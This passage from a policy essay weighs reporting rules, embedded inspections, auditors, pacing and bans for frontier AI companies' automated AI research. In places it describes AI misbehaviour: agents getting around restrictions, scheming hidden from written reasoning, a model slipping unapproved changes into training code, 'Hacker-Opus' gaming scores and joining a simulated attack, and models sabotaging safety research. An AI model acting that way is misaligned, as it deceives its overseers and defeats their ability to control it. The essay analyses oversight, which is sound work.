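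Confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. That is a drawback for the company, but finding such practices is the reason to require reports. A more serious danger is that companies will avoid looking for problems they would then have to disclose. Regulators can partly counter this by asking what staff did, such as whether they tried to defeat the company's own monitors, because an honest company that had not looked would have to admit it.

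Charnock and colleagues suggest four questions to start with for companies that find the full list too demanding. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones? What safeguards does it use? What share of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review?

They would have companies report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. They prefer separate reports to a section in each system card, because companies publish a card only when they launch a model, so research that leads to no product would go unreported. To define a significant change, they cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that companies update their reports when something invalidates the published safety case. In the January example, a company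 whose safety case relied on human approval of code changes would have to report immediately if it let the model approve its own changes in February. Checking whether the safety case still holds is a much clearer test than asking whether the model has changed "materially", although the company still has to apply it honestly.

### How much the public should know

Apollo would give the public only an outline because it worries that disclosing more could intensify the race. Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure. They want companies to publish information on how capable their internal models are, how their use of AI and human researchers is changing, and how they divide their computing power. Outside experts could then study how quickly automation is advancing without relying on the companies' own conclusions.

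Fist and colleagues consider the commercial and geopolitical risks of publication manageable. Leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would change little. Facts about a particular company's automation are more sensitive, but Fist and colleagues think the public's interest in them outweighs that sensitivity. They would still keep some breakthroughs confidential, especially those that foreign developers have not matched.

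However, they would not make companies publish most of this information. The law would require companies to publish only risk management information, such as their safety frameworks, and the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. They also support confidential incident reports to government and stronger whistleblower protection.

This makes publishing the most useful figures voluntary, and the company with the most to hide is likely to publish the least. It also conflicts with one of their own criteria for good policy, that it should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A cautious company that published how it used its computing power would help its competitors and might get nothing in return. A better compromise would be to require companies to give the sensitive figures to government promptly, and to publish combined figures for the whole industry after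 a delay. This would address Apollo's worry about racing and still give outside researchers some data.

### Carrying out SB 53

The value of these reports depends on who reads them and what they can check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify*, their November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that California still has basic choices to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also says the state must get enough information about serious incidents, strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

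Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in SB 53 for checking whether a company's summary matches what happens inside the company, and the law's text supports their finding. The state can penalise a materially false statement, but a summary gives officials little evidence for detecting one, and the law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. In September 2026, Newsom signed two further bills to establish independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, which may eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

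California has begun to hire people who can understand the reports. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced in July that the California Council on Science and Technology had placed two science advisers in the state government, one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at the Department of Technology. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical incidents with the companies' names removed. That report could include very few incidents if companies report only what the present definition covers.

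On 18 November, Newsom's office released *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommends measures that go well beyond reporting. California would set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting and require transparency about automated AI research. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

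## Is oversight enough without a ban?

Officials get most of their information about internal deployment from the companies and have little to check it against. Supporters of a ban can also argue that no official could stop the work even if it looked dangerous, and that adequate safeguards may not exist in time. Outside inspection is a fairly good remedy for the lack of independent evidence, but it does much less about the other two problems.

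### Inspection from inside the company

An embedded assessment is a review by independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, and who typically work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external connection. This shows how a model behaves in a test, but not what it has permission to do inside the company or whether anyone reads the alerts it sets off.

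The proposed assessments would cover at least three areas. Evaluators would check whether the company's monitors cover the most consequential work of its AI agents and catch harmful behaviour, and whether staff follow up the alerts. They would also check which tools, data and computing power the agents can reach, and whether the agents can get around their restrictions. Finally, they would assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. They would test versions saved during training as well as the finished model, because signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning.

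If a model proposes changes to its successor's training code, as in the earlier example, an embedded evaluator could compare the changes with the record of approvals, ask the engineers how carefully they read each change, and try to get an unapproved one through. An official who receives only a quarterly summary could not do any of these things.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company would have to explain any refusal. Access would be continuous, so evaluators could examine a model that changed daily without waiting for the next scheduled review. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would tell readers if a deletion affected their conclusions. A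 named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and later to a government agency if the company still did not deal with them.

There is some evidence that outside inspection works. METR's three-week exercise in March 2026, the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company, exposed flaws in Anthropic's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both exercises were short and narrow, so they are weak evidence of how well continuous inspection would work.

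Anthropic has begun a longer trial. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised evaluators employee-like access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only such authority as Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has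 long been concerned about AI risk.

The objection that companies can revoke access seems the most serious. METR's published findings suggest that social ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic, but a company that can end an inspection at will can do so when the findings matter most. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication, as one way to ease its worries about legal and reputational risk. Such clauses would defeat much of the purpose of inspection. They also recognise that voluntary inspection can expose a well-meaning company to lawsuits while protecting competitors that refuse to take part, which is a good reason to make inspection compulsory.

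### Who chooses the auditors

Outside auditing will soon be more common. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House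 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The companies choose the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude its riskiest systems from the audit. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that took payment from banks and gave top grades to the shaky mortgage securities those banks were selling.

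None of the December commitments requires an auditor to publish anything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models but also approved which non-public information it could disclose. That arrangement may be necessary to get companies to volunteer, but it is a poor basis for a public check because the public cannot tell whether a company withheld a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

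Illinois has gone further than the accord. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor. A better system would let a government agency assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on the industry. Even then, the auditors may not have good enough tests. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

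### Who can say no

Suppose an auditor finds that the model in the example can slip unapproved changes into the training code, but the company wants to keep using it. Under SB 53, California might be able to seek a penalty, but it could not order the company to stop. Apollo's internal board could refuse permission, but outsiders could veto this use only in the optional version with government officials on the board. Under the accord, a committee of the company's directors should make sure someone fixes the problem. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino reports.

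Neither SB 53 nor the accord lets an outsider block a company's internal use of a model. The federal government has other powers, and it used some in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both actions restricted access to finished models, and it is unclear whether officials could use the same powers to stop a company's own engineers from using a model to build the next one.

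An inspection system therefore needs an agency that can act on what the inspectors find. California's proposed shutdown power and Becker's bill would both be steps toward that. Officials would need the power to stop particular uses, but this does not require a ban on all automated AI research.

### Pacing

Pacing is an option between reporting and a ban. It means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, particularly automated AI research, without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that later gained over a hundred more signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that this is a request to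 prepare for coordination, not to slow down now.

The employees turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk starting one. Anthropic's decision to drop its own promise to pause suggests that such promises are unreliable under those conditions. A rule binding every company would remove at least the domestic part of the problem.

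The letter does not say what pacing would involve. Fist and colleagues propose that the government identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that work to serving customers, developing new applications, making further automation safer or making society more resilient. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but the aim would be to avoid a jump in hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos every week or every day. This would preserve many of the benefits of AI, but it depends on someone noticing that a company has crossed a threshold. Thresholds are also hard to set while researchers disagree about how much automation speeds up progress.

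Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer more specific rules. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they describe four options that the US could adopt by itself:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
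- **Minimum shares of computing power.** A company might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. Auditors inside the company would check the shares.
- **A limit on the models that do research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a ceiling.

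The example shares in the second option would leave a company only 5% of its computing power for everything else, including training new models, which is close to a pause. But the publication rule is clever because auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really safety research. A company that used the 25% to make its models more capable would have to give the results to its competitors.

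Under the age limit, a model that finished training in January could not help build its successor until October. At the rate METR found, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles two and a half times in nine months, so the models doing research would handle tasks about a sixth as long as the newest models could. The delay would also give evaluators time to find problems. Lorica is less convinced by the related idea that companies should release a model to the public three to nine months before using it in research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to training systems.

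Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best option if the government can carry it out well, since it rewards companies for finding safer methods. But a lot would depend on where the ceiling is set. Their example of 1% existential risk per month would add up to about 11% over a year. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, and they acknowledge that a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse a subjective standard.

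Another proposal, internal model transparency, aims to weaken companies' incentive to race to automate research. Once a company deployed a model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at rival companies. If Anthropic built an unusually good coding model, Google DeepMind could use it too, so Anthropic would gain less of an advantage. Rivals could also test the model for faults that its developer had missed. A regulator would have to stop companies from giving rivals a weakened version or charging them absurd prices, but it would not need to judge whether the model was safe.

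This proposal could backfire. In the short term it would probably speed up AI progress overall, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools. It would also give more people access to a model before anyone had established that it was safe. And companies would still want better coding models because they can sell them. The proposal might work alongside safety tests before internal use, but replacing those tests with it would be risky.

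### The case for stopping first

Khanna's case for a ban starts with the size of the possible harm. "There's actually a civilizational extinction risk," he told CNBC, as Stan reported in September. If he is right, a company should not continue automated research while still working out how to control the results.

The companies' timelines give this argument some support. According to Fist and colleagues, Altman has said that OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic might be only one or two years away from having one generation of AI build the next by itself. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If that is right, most safeguards begun in December 2026 would not be ready until after December 2028, at least nine months after OpenAI's target.

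Existing safeguards have also failed to detect misalignment. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that tended to pursue high scores instead of doing its tasks as intended. It readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. If a company used such a model to design its successor, inspectors might find the problem only after the model had influenced the successor's training.

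How urgent this is depends on whether automation is accelerating AI progress. In August, Fist and colleagues found mixed evidence. Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models above the earlier trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up. At the time, Fist and colleagues cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, about twice METR's November estimate of 3.6 months. The shorter estimate does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development, since more chips or better training data could explain some of the change, but it makes waiting for certainty harder to defend.

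### Problems a ban would have to solve

Self-improvement is hard to define, as shown by the coding model that edits its successor's training code. Lorica adds the case of an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. If the law covered only that case, companies could avoid it by having a person approve the selection. If it also covered engineers who use coding agents, it would prohibit much of the ordinary work at every frontier AI company. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement avoids this problem by covering human researchers too, but it would then ban a large part of AI research, not only its automation.

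A ban would also delay benefits. Fist and colleagues mention faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. Khanna can reply that his ban would end once safeguards existed, and that people could go on using the models they already have. A harder problem is that automated research may help produce those safeguards. Fist and colleagues report that in one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget managed 23%. A ban without an exemption for safety work could therefore delay the safeguards needed to lift it.

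The exemption would also carry risks. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI systems may become better at improving capabilities than at improving alignment, because training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A scheming model could also sabotage the safety research assigned to it. An exemption limited to published safety research, like the one Lifland and colleagues would enforce through shares of computing power, seems a reasonable compromise.

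Rivals abroad are a problem for both bans and pacing. An American law does not bind a Chinese company, which could continue its research and catch up. Khanna's bill calls for the administration to seek enforceable agreements with China and other adversaries and to use targeted export controls, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is a proposal for such an agreement. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. But Chinese companies also do their own research, so a long American ban without an agreement would probably reduce or eliminate the US lead.

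Enforcing a ban on self-improvement would require at least as much visibility into companies as oversight does. From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much the same whether a person or an AI system designed the training run, so inspectors would need to see the logs, the code and the record of who made each decision. To provide this kind of visibility, Khanna's bill would place auditors inside the labs who would report directly to a federal agency.

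A broader ban could be easier to enforce. Lifland and colleagues think a complete pause on improving frontier models is relatively simple to check, because officials do not have to distinguish permitted from forbidden research. A legislature would therefore have to choose between a narrow ban that preserves more useful work but requires constant inspection, and a broad ban that is simpler to police but stops much more of that work.

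### Dean Ball's lighter approach

The policy writer Dean Ball would not impose safety standards yet, let alone a ban. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argues that policymakers do not know enough to write good standards for automated research, and that trying would probably make safety worse. He sees the lack of prescribed safeguards in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as partly a strength, but he worries that nobody verifies whether companies follow their own policies.

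Ball proposes that private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, check companies' safety claims and report what they find. He compares them to financial auditors, whose fees he puts at less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue on average. Congress might not have to pass a law, because insurers could refuse to cover companies that failed verification. He illustrates the need with a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a day of its release, the campaign group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and there was no trusted body to settle the matter.

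He acknowledges that the industry could capture its verifiers, that their fees could keep out new companies, and that the checks could turn into box-ticking. He also discloses that he advises an AI verification institute and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

The comparison with accounting has a weakness that Ball does not resolve. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against common principles that the company did not write. Until common standards exist, Ball's verifiers would mainly check a company against its own safety policy, which the company can weaken at any time. They could establish whether the company had followed its policy, but not whether the policy was adequate.

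Ball's case for waiting also depends on having time to learn. He expects better AI to improve both the available safeguards and people's understanding of which ones they need. But he thinks automated research could realistically lead to superintelligence within a few months to two years of starting in earnest. If it took only a few months, Congress would have no time to create an agency with the power to halt a project after the verifiers warned of danger. It would have to create the agency and grant it that power beforehand, even if it left the detailed standards for later.
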